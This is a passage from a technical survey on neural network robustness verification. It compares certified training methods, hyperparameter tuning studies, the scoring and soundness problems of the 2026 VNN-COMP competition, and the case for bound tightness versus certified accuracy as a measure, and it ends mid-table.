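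The weaker restriction helps at small budgets. On the four-layer network at 2/255, SABR lowered Mao and colleagues' ratio from 0.803 to 0.182, raised clean accuracy from 63.0% to 75.6%, and raised certified accuracy from 51.3% to 57.7%. At 8/255, the ratio stayed at 0.950 and certified accuracy was 31.2%, nearly the same as IBP's 31.0%. When Mao and colleagues gradually reduced λ on CNN-7 at 2/255, clean and certified accuracy both rose until λ reached about 0.4, and then certified accuracy began to fall.

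### An early attempt at fair tuning

Every training method has settings such as the learning rate, the number of epochs over which the budget grows, and the loss weights. Papers on new methods often copied older methods' published results, which came from different schedules, verifiers and amounts of tuning. CTBENCH, the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, implemented the main methods in one codebase with the same architecture, the same verifier and a systematic search for good settings. It also fixed errors in how earlier code normalised the values inside the network.

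Almost every method improved, and the older ones often improved most. The table shows how much higher the best method's certified accuracy is than IBP's.

| Dataset and budget | Lead in published results | Lead in CTBENCH |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.44 points | 0.26 points |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.52 points | 0.15 points |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.39 points | 8.42 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.47 points | 0.13 points |
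| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 8.22 points | 7.91 points |

At the two large budgets, more than two-thirds of the lead disappeared. On MNIST at 0.3, the remaining lead is 15 test images. Hybrid training's advantage on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet is much larger, and most of it remained.

CTBENCH also shows that few test images distinguish the training methods. Mao and colleagues took MNIST networks from six training methods at perturbation radius 0.3 and counted how many the verifier could certify on each image. It certified all six on 9,180 images and none on 452. If the methods failed independently, the expected counts would be about 6,816 and 0. Only the remaining 368 images can separate the methods, so a random sample of 100 test images would contain about four of them.

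The search aimed for certified accuracy, sometimes at the expense of clean accuracy. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, CTBENCH's MTL-IBP network had 1.17 points higher certified accuracy than the published one, but 1.29 points lower clean accuracy.

### Comparing whole fronts

Kaulen and colleagues compare training methods by their Pareto fronts, so they don't have to choose one balance between clean and certified accuracy. One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. A method's Pareto front consists of its networks that no other dominates. Comparing two methods' fronts shows which has higher certified accuracy at each level of clean accuracy.

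They built each front as follows:

1. Choose wide ranges for all the settings, including values that earlier papers had rejected.
2. Train 100 networks, using the results so far to choose the next settings, and repeat with two more random seeds. This gives 300 trials for each method on each benchmark.
3. Screen the networks with IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN, as described earlier.
4. Take the networks on the resulting front, drop near-duplicates, and verify the rest with α,β-CROWN.

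To save time, the search ignores networks that fall below a minimum on either accuracy. Even so, tuning one method on TinyImageNet took about 760 to 1,580 hours on one GPU.

The table shows clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The last column gives the network that Kaulen and colleagues selected from each front for comparison with CTBENCH.

| Method | Original or updated papers | CTBENCH | Kaulen and colleagues |
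|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.84% / 52.85% | 67.49% / 55.99% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.52% / 53.97% | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
| SABR | 79.24% / 62.84% | 77.86% / 63.61% | 80.15% / 64.44% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11% / 63.24% | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.87% / 64.54% |

Kaulen and colleagues report that CROWN-IBP's clean accuracy improved by nearly 6 points over the best earlier results. The network they compare with the one from the original CROWN-IBP paper has 76.78% clean and 59.86% certified accuracy, gains of 5.26 and 5.89 points. The original network had a different architecture, so not all of this gain comes from tuning. Compared with the CTBENCH network, which has the same architecture as theirs, the gains are 8.73 points in clean accuracy and 3.83 in certified accuracy. Some of this improvement may come from leaving out a shortcut that speeds up CROWN-IBP training.

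One of the neglected settings was the weight of the ordinary loss on clean images. Early IBP and CROWN-IBP training reduced this weight gradually, but later papers dropped the clean loss altogether. In the search, keeping the clean loss produced better networks with both methods.

Tuning also changed the ranking of the newer methods. MTL-IBP dominates SABR in both earlier columns, but in the last column neither dominates, and their certified accuracy differs by only 0.10 points. Another SABR network on the front reaches 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy, so SABR is the better choice when clean accuracy matters more.

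The change on TinyImageNet was larger. In CTBENCH, MTL-IBP certified 27.73% and SABR 20.96%. The best figures that Kaulen and colleagues list are 30.67% and 28.86%, so MTL-IBP's lead shrank from 6.77 points to 1.81. Most of SABR's apparent weakness came from its settings. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, all four methods contributed to the combined front and differed little.

A front from a single search also includes some networks that are there by chance. In the three-seed retraining mentioned earlier, some of the selected configurations dominated others, so Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of less than 0.5 points as insignificant.

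A simpler search may be enough when 300 trials are too many and good settings are already known. Kaulen and colleagues trained MTL-IBP with 20 values of α and kept its other published settings. When they compared the results using CROWN, the full search did about as well as the simpler one at 8/255 and somewhat better at 2/255.

### Tuning on the test set

Researchers in this field commonly choose settings by test accuracy, as CTBENCH does and as Kaulen and colleagues do in their main experiments. When many configurations are equally good, the one with the highest test score will usually have been lucky on those images. With a certified accuracy of 64% and 10,000 test images, the standard error is 0.48 percentage points. If 20 equally good networks had independent errors, the highest-scoring one would score about 0.9 points too high on average. The real inflation should be smaller, because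 the networks tend to fail on the same images.

Kaulen and colleagues measured the effect of tuning on the test set by repeating the search on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images held out for choosing the settings, then evaluating the selected networks on the test set. At 2/255, the fronts tuned on the test set dominated those tuned on the held-out images for every method, and at 8/255 they almost always did. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that published results substantially overstate how well the networks do on new images.

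The direction of this effect is clear, but its size is less certain. Holding out a fifth of the training images also leaves less data for training, which could explain some of the gap unless the final networks are trained on the full set. A better test would give both kinds of tuning equal training data and evaluate the selected networks on a third set of images used in neither search.

Tuning on the test set weakens claims about how a network will perform on other images and how one training method compares with another, especially if one method had far more tuning trials. The proofs for individual images remain valid.

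### What a certified-accuracy table shows about a verifier

Most tables in papers on certified training use a different network in each row, so they are of little use for comparing verifiers. In their MNIST experiment, however, Jovanović and colleagues ran each relaxation on all the networks. The table gives certified accuracy at 0.3. Their appendix appears to swap the headings for CROWN and DeepZ, so the columns here follow their main results.

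| Trained with | IBP | hBox | CROWN-IBP | DeepZ | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 86.8% | 86.8% | 64.9% | 12.4% | 46.7% |
| hBox | 83.7% | 83.7% | 73.4% | 26.3% | 50.3% |
| CROWN-IBP | 0% | 0.2% | 75.4% | 59.5% | 67.6% |
| DeepZ | 0.4% | 25.8% | 60.9% | 69.8% | 74.0% |
| CROWN | 0% | 0.3% | 55.1% | 65.2% | 70.2% |

The diagonal, from 86.8% at the top left to 70.2% at the bottom right, repeats the results at the start of this section. Its entries come from different networks, so it does not rank the verifiers. Each row compares them on one network. IBP has the highest value on the diagonal but certifies almost nothing in the last three rows. CROWN beats IBP in those rows and loses to it in the first two. Only hBox and IBP keep the same order throughout, with hBox at least as high in every row, as its dominance guarantees.

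CROWN also certifies more images on the DeepZ-trained network (74.0%) than on the CROWN-trained one (70.2%), so training with CROWN was not the best choice here, even for verification with CROWN.

Using one complete verifier for every network removes much of this dependence, but the settings may still suit a particular verifier. In Kaulen and colleagues' search, a network that only branch and bound could certify would have scored badly in the third step and never reached α,β-CROWN. Their fronts are therefore biased towards networks that the faster verifiers can certify.

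When two papers use different verifiers, accuracy under attack can help separate the effects of verification and training. CTBENCH used MN-BaB, while Kaulen and colleagues used α,β-CROWN. CTBENCH's CROWN-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 had a certified accuracy of 57.11% and an accuracy under attack of 57.28%. A better verifier could have added at most 0.17 points, so nearly all of the rise to the 60.94% reported by Kaulen and colleagues must come from their new network. For MTL-IBP, the gap was 3.28 points, so the rise from 64.41% to 64.54% could come entirely from the change of verifier.

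## Counting solved instances and catching false proofs

Verifier developers also use a third measure, the number of instances each tool decides from a fixed list. Each instance has its own network, property and time limit, and a valid counterexample counts as much as a proof. As with certified accuracy, a tighter bound improves the score only if it changes a verdict. But the instances can come from many networks, and whoever draws up the list can leave out the easy ones.

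### Why a looser bound can solve more

Branch and bound computes a bound for every subproblem, so its running time is roughly the number of subproblems multiplied by the time per bound. If it has to split every branch d times, it computes 2ᵈ⁺¹ − 1 bounds.

Suppose a tight bound takes 1 second to compute and settles every subproblem after five levels of splitting, which takes 63 bounds and 63 seconds. A loose bound that takes 0.01 seconds and needs ten levels computes 2,047 bounds in about 20 seconds. With a limit of 30 seconds, only the loose bound solves the instance. If the loose bound needed 13 levels, it would take 164 seconds and the tight one would be faster. Each extra level doubles the work, so a bound that is 100 times slower to compute is faster overall only if it needs about seven fewer levels (log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6).

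Loose bounds also improve as the verifier splits the problem. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) points out that a neuron can be stable over part of a region even if it is unstable over the whole. More of the network is therefore linear in the smaller subproblems, so a tight relaxation helps less there.

In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) ran β-CROWN and MN-BaB on 2,500 instances from MNIST ReLU networks, with a perturbation budget of 0.012 and a time limit of one hour. MN-BaB adds multi-neuron constraints to linear bound propagation.

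| | β-CROWN | MN-BaB |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 2,247 | 2,103 |
| Timeouts | 2 | 96 |
| Other errors | 251 | 301 |
| Average time | 96 s | 325 s |

Failures account for most of the average times reported for β-CROWN and MN-BaB. The averages cover the 2,308 instances that at least one of three GPU verifiers solved, and each failure counts as the full 3,600 seconds. These failures contribute about 95 of β-CROWN's 96 seconds and 320 of MN-BaB's 325. On the instances they solved, β-CROWN averaged about 1 second and MN-BaB about 6.

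MN-BaB's 94 extra timeouts could be explained by its tighter bounds taking too long to compute. But the tools differ in other ways, and MN-BaB was faster on many individual instances. Shmuel and Katz's experiment with Marabou, described earlier, is a better test because it changed only the starting bounds. In that experiment, the slowest and probably tightest bounds led to by far the fewest solved queries on the piecewise linear networks. The best test would run the same branch-and-bound code, with the same rule for choosing splits, with each of two bounding methods.

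### The 2026 competition

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, counts solved instances on a large scale. Thirteen tools took part in 2026. The organisers ran them on equally priced cloud machines, with networks and properties in shared file formats. The main track had 24 benchmarks (sets of related instances), with 3,373 instances in total.

In the scoring that Ladner and colleagues describe, a tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for an incorrect result, and gets nothing for an undecided instance. A tool that finishes within the time limit gets no bonus for speed. On each benchmark, the organisers scale the points so that the best tool gets 100, and a tool with a negative total gets zero. The final score is the sum over all benchmarks, so the maximum is 2,400.

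| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share solved | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 59.0% | 0 |

Vibecheck is a newcomer that its developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

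Every benchmark has the same weight, so an instance in a small benchmark is worth far more points than one in a large benchmark. One instance of cersyve, a control systems benchmark with 12 instances, is worth 8.3 points. One instance of safeNLP, which has 1,080 instances and uses small networks that classify sentences, is worth less than 0.1. More than half of α,β-CROWN's 65-point lead over Vibecheck corresponds to 14 extra counterexamples on a traffic sign benchmark, which were worth 38.9 points. The number of solved instances therefore helps in interpreting the score.

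The choice of benchmarks may also favour some tools. Participants propose the benchmarks and vote on which to include in the main track, and developers tune their tools. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 benchmarks. This doesn't make the results wrong, but readers with a different kind of network should expect a smaller lead, or none.

### Why the solved share is not a certified accuracy

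α,β-CROWN solved 80% of the instances in the competition's CIFAR-100 benchmark, but this doesn't mean that 80% of CIFAR-100 images are certifiably robust on those networks. The figure includes counterexamples, and the proposers had filtered the images.

To make the benchmark harder, they removed every image that plain CROWN could verify. They kept some images with known adversarial examples (about 18% of the instances) to help expose unsound tools. They filtered the TinyImageNet benchmark similarly. For the ViT benchmark, which uses small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, they removed images that a CROWN-like method could verify and images that a strong PGD attack could break.

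For example, suppose a network classifies 700 of 1,000 test images correctly. An attack breaks 150 of them and CROWN certifies 350, which leaves 200 for the benchmark. If branch and bound then proves 120 of the 200, the certified accuracy is (350 + 120)/1,000 = 47%, but the solved share is 120/200 = 60%. CROWN alone has a certified accuracy of 35% and a solved share of zero, because the benchmark excludes the images it certifies.

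The competition's baseline tool, SuperSimple, shows the same effect on real benchmarks. It runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, without branching. Each cell below gives the number of proofs, then the number of counterexamples.

| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|
| malbeware (malware classification) | 150 | 121 / 29 | 120 / 29 |
| CORA | 180 | 25 / 127 | 21 / 126 |
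| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 / 33 | 0 / 33 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 139 / 38 | 0 / 35 |

SuperSimple proved nothing on the two filtered benchmarks, although α-CROWN can certify many images in an ordinary test set. SuperSimple still solved 16.5% of the CIFAR-100 instances by finding counterexamples. It solved all but one of the malbeware instances, so that benchmark can hardly separate modern tools. Ladner and colleagues say they entered a simple baseline partly to find such benchmarks.

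On the traffic sign benchmark, α,β-CROWN got the full 100 points by finding counterexamples for 80% of the instances, without proving any. A table of solved instances should therefore list proofs and counterexamples separately. To estimate certified accuracy, researchers also need to run the tools on an unfiltered random sample.

### Making easy instances harder

Filtering out instances that are too easy can leave mostly instances that no tool can solve. The Challenging Certified Training benchmark, described earlier, addresses this by sampling from several levels of difficulty. Relusplitter, by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, instead takes an existing instance and makes its network harder to verify by turning stable neurons into unstable ones, without changing the function the network computes.

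A simple identity shows how this is possible. For any number t,

ReLU(z) = ReLU(t + ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z))

because the expression inside the outer ReLU always equals z. Suppose z ranges from 1 to 3. The original neuron is stable, so a linear verifier treats it exactly. With t = 2, the inputs to the two new inner neurons range from −1 to 1, so both are unstable. At z = 2, linear bounds now put the output at no less than 1.5, whatever slope the verifier picks for the lower line, while the true value is 2. The network's answers haven't changed, but the verifier has a gap to close.

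Rewriting of this kind doesn't help with instances that are already too hard, but it can make an easy one moderately difficult, and it lets researchers reuse old benchmarks. The 2026 set has 120 instances, counting the originals and the rewritten versions, which get three times the original time limit. The originals come from four older benchmarks, including the aircraft collision-avoidance networks.

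SuperSimple solved 52 of the 120 instances, PyRAT 94 and NeuralSAT 108. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all of them, so the results distinguish the three lower-scoring verifiers but not the top two. Comparing results on each original instance and its rewritten version would show how much difficulty the rewriting added, which can't be determined from the totals.

The pairs could also be used to check soundness. Both versions compute the same function, so they must have the same answer, apart from rounding. A tool has a bug if it proves the property for one version and finds a valid counterexample for the other.

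### Tools that solve different instances

A tool that ranks lower by total instances solved may still solve some that the winner can't. König and colleagues argue that this is hard to see in the literature because researchers typically test a new method on a few benchmarks, often created for that method, and often don't make clear why they chose their baselines. As a result, researchers have claimed state-of-the-art performance for several methods that have never been compared directly.

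Their own study used 79 networks from public repositories, 41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10, with 100 images for each. They ran eight complete verifiers with default settings, since most users wouldn't know how to tune them. The experiments took about 16 CPU-years and one GPU-year.

They found that the leading verifiers often complement one another. The table shows the results when two CPU verifiers split the hour that one would get alone. Each row covers 2,500 instances from ReLU networks at a perturbation budget of 0.012.

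| Dataset | Best tool alone | Second tool alone | Both, 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VeriNet, 1,799 | nnenum, 1,754 | 1,817 |
| CIFAR-10 | Neurify, 915 | VeriNet, 841 | 963 |

The combination solves 1% more instances than the best single tool on MNIST and 5% more on CIFAR-10, without using extra computing time.

König and colleagues also measure how much each tool adds to a group. Let s(V) be the number of instances that at least one tool in the group V solves. A tool's **marginal contribution** is the drop in s(V) when it is removed from the group. Its **Shapley value** is the increase in s(V) when it is added, averaged over every order in which the tools could be added.

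For example, if tool A solves 60 of 100 instances, including all 52 that tool B solves, A's marginal contribution is 8 and B's is 0. The Shapley values are (60 + 8)/2 = 34 for A and (52 + 0)/2 = 26 for B. If A and B solve the same numbers of instances but have only 36 in common, their marginal contributions rise to 24 and 16 and their Shapley values to 42 and 34. In both cases, the Shapley values add up to the number of instances that at least one of the tools solves, which is 60 in the first case and 76 in the second.

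The two measures can give very different results. Among the three GPU verifiers, β-CROWN solved the most MNIST instances and had the largest Shapley value, but its marginal contribution was zero because the other two, MN-BaB and BaDNB, together solved every instance that it did. Someone choosing a single tool should still pick β-CROWN, since the marginal contribution matters only to someone who already has the other two.

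Part of this complementarity comes from differences in software support, not in the verification methods. BaDNB solved 1,188 of the MNIST instances, fewer than either rival, but all 1,312 of its failures were errors, not timeouts. Some occurred because it didn't support a network's structure. On CIFAR-10, where it could read most of the networks, it solved 2,332 instances, the most of any verifier. Each of the five CPU verifiers failed with errors of this kind on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 CIFAR-10 instances. A low count is therefore evidence of loose bounds only if the verifier had few errors.

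The time limit mattered much less in this study. To compare tools at equal cost, König and colleagues divided the GPU verifiers' one-hour limit by 46.9, the ratio of cloud prices, which left about 77 seconds. β-CROWN still solved 2,245 MNIST instances, two fewer than with the full hour.

When they analysed the 2022 competition results in the same way, they found strong complementarity among the CPU tools but very little among the GPU tools, where β-CROWN was ahead almost everywhere. They attribute the difference mainly to the competition's smaller set of networks, 17 compared with 79. Tuning by the developers probably also contributed, since it removes many of the errors an ordinary user would run into.

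### How a false proof improves every score

All of these measures are reliable only if the tools' answers are right. A verifier with a bug that makes it return a lower bound of 1 on every margin would appear to have very tight bounds and unlimited certified radii, and would report every instance as proved within seconds.

The usual procedure for certified accuracy would not expose the bug, because it first sets aside the inputs that an attack breaks. Those are exactly the inputs on which a proof would be visibly false. The faulty verifier then certifies every remaining input, so its certified accuracy equals the accuracy under attack, which is the highest value a sound verifier could reach.

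One tool in the competition, SobolBox, scored well on some benchmarks without proving anything. It samples the input region, searches for the largest and smallest outputs, and reports a property as proved if all the outputs it found are safe. Its developer acknowledges that these answers are unsound. It still got the full 100 points on two benchmarks, and on the collision-avoidance networks it got credit for 115 proofs with no penalty. On a benchmark of image-generating networks, it got credit for nine proofs, one more than any other tool, but two incorrect results reduced its score there to zero.

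The penalty does not remove the incentive to guess. If a tool's answer is wrong with probability p, its expected score is 10(1 − p) − 150p, which is positive whenever p is below 6.25%. A tool that guesses "proved" after a long failed attack could easily be wrong less often than that. NNV and n2v include methods with only probabilistic guarantees, and the organisers score these on the same scale as proofs.

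The organisers can penalise a false proof only if a tool finds a counterexample. When tools disagree, they require a counterexample from the tool that reports a violation, and they accept the proof if that tool can't supply a valid one. False proofs are therefore hardest to catch on benchmarks without known counterexamples. On ViT, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN, in second place, proved 123. Ladner and colleagues' report includes a warning from the benchmark's proposers that ViT may not reveal unsound tools.

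ACT's result is suspect because it proved only 35 instances on CIFAR-100, where α,β-CROWN proved 127, and it had ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. But nobody has shown that any of its 200 proofs is false. Excluding ACT from the benchmark with those 200 proofs would raise α,β-CROWN's score there from 61.5 to 100 without changing the tools' overall ranking.

### Incorrect results in 2026

Eight of the thirteen tools had at least one incorrect result in the main track:

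| Tool | Incorrect results | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on safeNLP, the rest on 16 others |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 on three others |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distribution shifts, 3 on collision avoidance |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generation |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

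The count includes missing and invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples it wrote out, which probably explains most of its 955. An invalid counterexample is less serious than a false proof because anyone can check it by running the network once. Future reports should count the two separately.

The penalties affected the ranking. NeuralSAT solved 89.2% of the safeNLP instances correctly but got no points on that benchmark because of its 86 incorrect results. If it had left those 86 instances undecided, it would have gained 89.2 points and finished just ahead of PyRAT, in third place.

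### Stricter checks on counterexamples

A counterexample can settle a disagreement only if the organisers can tell whether it is valid, and rounding makes this difficult near a boundary. In earlier years, they allowed counterexamples to violate the constraints by a small tolerance. The tolerance changes the problem, because a robust instance may have a misclassified point just outside its input box.

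In the three-input network from the tightness comparison, for example, x₃ = 0.6 and a budget of 0.2999 give a worst-case margin of 0.6 − 0.5998 = 0.0002, so the input is robust. The point x₁ = 0.3001, x₂ = 0 has a margin of −0.0002 but lies 0.0002 outside the box. With a tolerance of 0.0002, the organisers would accept it as a counterexample, and a verifier with a correct proof could lose 150 points.

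In 2026 they changed the rules:

1. The submitted input must satisfy the input constraints exactly.
2. The organisers compute the output themselves, with a fixed version of a standard program for running networks.
3. If the output also violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that reported a proof gets the penalty.
4. If the output does so only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool gets its 10 points, but its rivals get no penalty.

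The fourth rule protects tools whose arithmetic differs slightly from the reference program's. It also lets a proof and a counterexample for the same instance both earn full points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program rounds too, so its verdict on a point extremely close to the boundary can depend on the software version. Using a single version makes the verdict reproducible, but it could still be wrong.

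König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, notes that even leading verifiers sometimes give contradictory results. He treated instances where they disagreed as robust, because some of the tools don't return counterexamples by default. This risks giving credit for a false proof, so it would be better to request the counterexample and run the network on it.

### Benchmarks with known answers

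A more direct test uses instances whose answers the organisers know in advance. But most verifiers begin with an attack, and if it finds a counterexample, the tool gives the right answer without running the code that might contain a bug.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) solves this by training networks to misclassify certain chosen points but to be correct and robust almost everywhere else, so that attacks rarely find these counterexamples. A verifier then has to attempt a proof, and any proof it reports is false. The benchmark's 206 hidden counterexamples exposed bugs in three established tools, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

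A benchmark of this kind also needs robust instances, because a tool that never attempts a proof would report no false proofs. In the 2026 competition's version, only some of the 60 instances have hidden counterexamples. Five tools each proved 14 instances. α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed the benchmark, found 45 counterexamples and got the remaining instance wrong. Vibecheck found only 39 but scored higher because it made no mistakes. PyRAT also made no mistakes but found only seven, which shows how well the counterexamples are hidden.

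SAT ReLU gets its known answers from logic. Edoardo Manino, who proposed it, generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas and turned each into a ReLU network with one hidden layer. A formula consists of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and it is satisfiable if some choice of true (1) and false (0) makes every clause true. One way to encode this clause is

ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂)

which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network's first output can then be 1 minus the sum of these terms, which reaches 1 only if every clause is true. The inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so a second output has to rule out fractions. For each variable, the expression ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − ½) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. A counterexample exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

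Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, answered all 100 instances correctly. NNV and n2v found all 50 counterexamples but proved none of the other instances, so their 50% scores indicate weak bounds rather than unsoundness. SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers.

Passing these tests doesn't prove a tool sound. The 2026 SoundnessBench networks contain only linear, convolutional and ReLU layers, along with reshaping, so a bug in the code for attention layers would go unnoticed. Anyone comparing verifiers can add some further checks at little cost:

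1. Run each verifier on the inputs that the attack broke. Any proof there is false.
2. Compare each lower bound with the smallest margin that the attack found. A bound above that margin is wrong, apart from rounding, even if both are positive.
3. Run the network on random points in the region and check that every neuron's value lies within its computed bounds.

The second check can catch errors on robust inputs, where the verdict happens to be right. ACT includes a version of the third check but still had ten incorrect results, so sampling alone isn't enough.

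### Checking the verifier and its proofs

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a proof that is correct for exact arithmetic may not hold for the deployed network, which rounds its calculations.

One way to catch errors in a verifier's mathematics is to check its bounding rules automatically. Developers normally prove by hand that these rules are sound. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) introduced ProveSound, which checks them with a logic solver. The developer writes the rules in a small special-purpose language, and the solver searches for values that could break them. ProveSound represents the surrounding network symbolically, so one check can cover networks of any architecture.

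The upper line for an unstable ReLU is h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). If a developer forgot the l in the numerator and wrote h ≤ uz/(u − l), a solver could return the counterexample l = −1, u = 1 and z = 0.5, where the faulty upper bound is 0.25 but h is 0.5. The check covers the rules the developer wrote in this language, so a mistake in the separate, faster code that runs on a graphics processor could still produce false proofs.

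Proof production avoids that problem by checking each answer instead of the tool. The verifier writes out enough detail for a much simpler program to confirm the result. For branch and bound, this could be the list of subproblems with the multipliers used to bound each one. Any valid choice of multipliers gives a sound bound, so the checker only has to confirm that the subproblems cover the whole region and recompute each bound, in exact arithmetic if necessary. Ladner and colleagues list requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. The main obstacle is likely to be proof size, since a run that creates a million subproblems would need a record for every one it proved without further splitting.

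## The case for each measure, and which to use for which claim

Researchers disagree about which measure matters, even when every proof is sound. Those who design relaxations tend to report bound tightness, while those who train networks report certified accuracy. Both groups have good arguments, but some hold only under conditions that papers often leave out.

### Arguments for tightness

Tightness isolates the verifier because nothing else in the comparison changes, which is the usual argument for using it. Certified accuracy isolates the verifier equally well if both verifiers run on the same network and test images.

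Tightness is the more detailed measure. It can improve without producing any new proofs, but the improvement can still save a lot of work in branch and bound. If each split raises the bound by 0.25, a verifier that starts at −2 needs nine levels of splitting to get above zero, which means computing 1,023 bounds. One that starts at −0.5 needs three levels and 15 bounds, so it finishes sooner unless each of its bounds takes more than 68 times as long to compute.

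Salman and colleagues make a broader claim, that "in all cases, tighter estimates should lead to better results". This is true for a fixed network and unlimited time, but it can fail under a time limit. It often fails in training, where looser bounds can produce networks with higher certified accuracy. They partly concede this, writing that the convex relaxation barrier is not necessarily a problem if the goal is to train networks with low certified error, and they give IBP training as an example.

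Tightness matters most when the user needs the bound itself and not only its sign. *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) gives reachability analysis as a case that needs tight bounds. In reachability analysis, the verifier computes a region that contains every output the network can produce. If the network steers a vehicle, the range of possible steering commands determines the range of positions at the next step, which is the input to the next calculation. If each step makes the range 10% too wide and the errors compound, the range is 6.7 times its true width after 20 steps. Certified accuracy doesn't apply here because the network doesn't assign inputs to classes.

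### Arguments for certified accuracy

Maleki and colleagues argue most directly against using tightness as the measure. They say that comparing bounds on a fixed input shows only which relaxation is tighter, not how robust networks are on datasets such as MNIST, and is therefore seldom used. They call certified accuracy "intuitive and directly comparable across methods".

Their first point is fair, because a gap of 0.3 between two margin bounds doesn't show how many images are safe. But papers on new relaxations still compare bounds or certified radii quite often. Certified accuracies are also less directly comparable than their argument suggests, since Maleki and colleagues themselves acknowledge that a score can drop because the network was trained for a different verifier.

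A better argument for certified accuracy is that it covers many inputs. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that network designers typically want to know about robustness around all relevant inputs, not just one. A test set is only a sample of those inputs, but certified accuracy on it is much closer to what designers want than a bound on a single image.

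Certified accuracy also depends on both training and verification. Li and colleagues credit the two jointly for the high scores on their leaderboard. This suits someone who wants a certifiably robust classifier, whatever the source of the improvement. It is a drawback for someone comparing verifiers, because certified accuracy can rise without any progress in verification, as it did when researchers retuned old training methods.

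Running both verifiers on both networks separates the two contributions. For example, suppose a paper introduces a new training method and a new verifier, with these certified accuracies:

| | Old verifier | New verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Old network | 50% | 54% |
| New network | 57% | 63% |

The total gain is 13 points, from 50% to 63%. The new verifier adds 4 points on the old network, and the new network adds 7 points with the old verifier. The remaining 2 points appear only when the new network and the new verifier are used together. If a paper reports only the 50% and the 63%, readers can't tell how much of the gain came from the training and how much from the verifier.

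### How much depends on the random seed

Two networks can also differ in certified accuracy by chance. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their random seeds. They stopped training each one when it reached 99.4% clean accuracy, then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images with a limit of five minutes per image. At a perturbation budget of 0.007, certified accuracy averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, compared with 0.057 points for clean accuracy.

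Le and Cao compare this spread with the gains of up to 9.85 points reported in 11 papers on certified robustness. They conclude that such gains are probably unconvincing without confidence intervals. This conclusion is too strong, because they used ordinary rather than certified training. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated certified training with different seeds, the standard deviation was at most 0.5 points.

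The choice of budget also exaggerates the differences between Le and Cao's networks. Mean certified accuracy fell from 81.6% at a budget of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points per 0.001. A spread of 28.9 points between seeds therefore corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.001, or about 14%, in certified radius. That difference is still real, but it looks much less extreme than the spread in certified accuracy. This is a good reason to report radii as well when certified accuracy falls steeply near the chosen budget.

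Le and Cao also object to picking the best seed, because this treats the seed as another setting to tune. The objection is sound for claims about a training method, but if the claim is about one particular network, choosing the best seed is fine as long as the final score comes from images not used to choose it. On MNIST, the seeds that did well on the first 50 images also did well on the other 50, with a correlation of at least 0.96.

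The correlation was much weaker on photographs of Mars, which the networks classified by whether they showed frost. Le and Cao conclude that certified robustness may not carry over to new images. But each half had only 50 images, so sampling error alone has a standard deviation of up to 7 points. The seeds differed by about 5 to 6 points for most budgets, so sampling error could have hidden a real correlation.

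### Verifiers that work however the network was trained

Li and colleagues want developers to build verifiers that don't rely heavily on special properties of the network, and so can certify most networks that are robustly trained or resist attacks well. Neither tightness on one network nor the best certified accuracy on a leaderboard measures whether a verifier can do this.

One way to measure it is to run each verifier on networks from several training methods and report its worst result. The MNIST experiment on the paradox of certified training already contains the necessary data, since it tested five relaxations on five networks at a budget of 0.3:

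| Relaxation | Best of five networks | Worst of five networks |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 86.8% | 0% |
| hBox | 86.8% | 0.2% |
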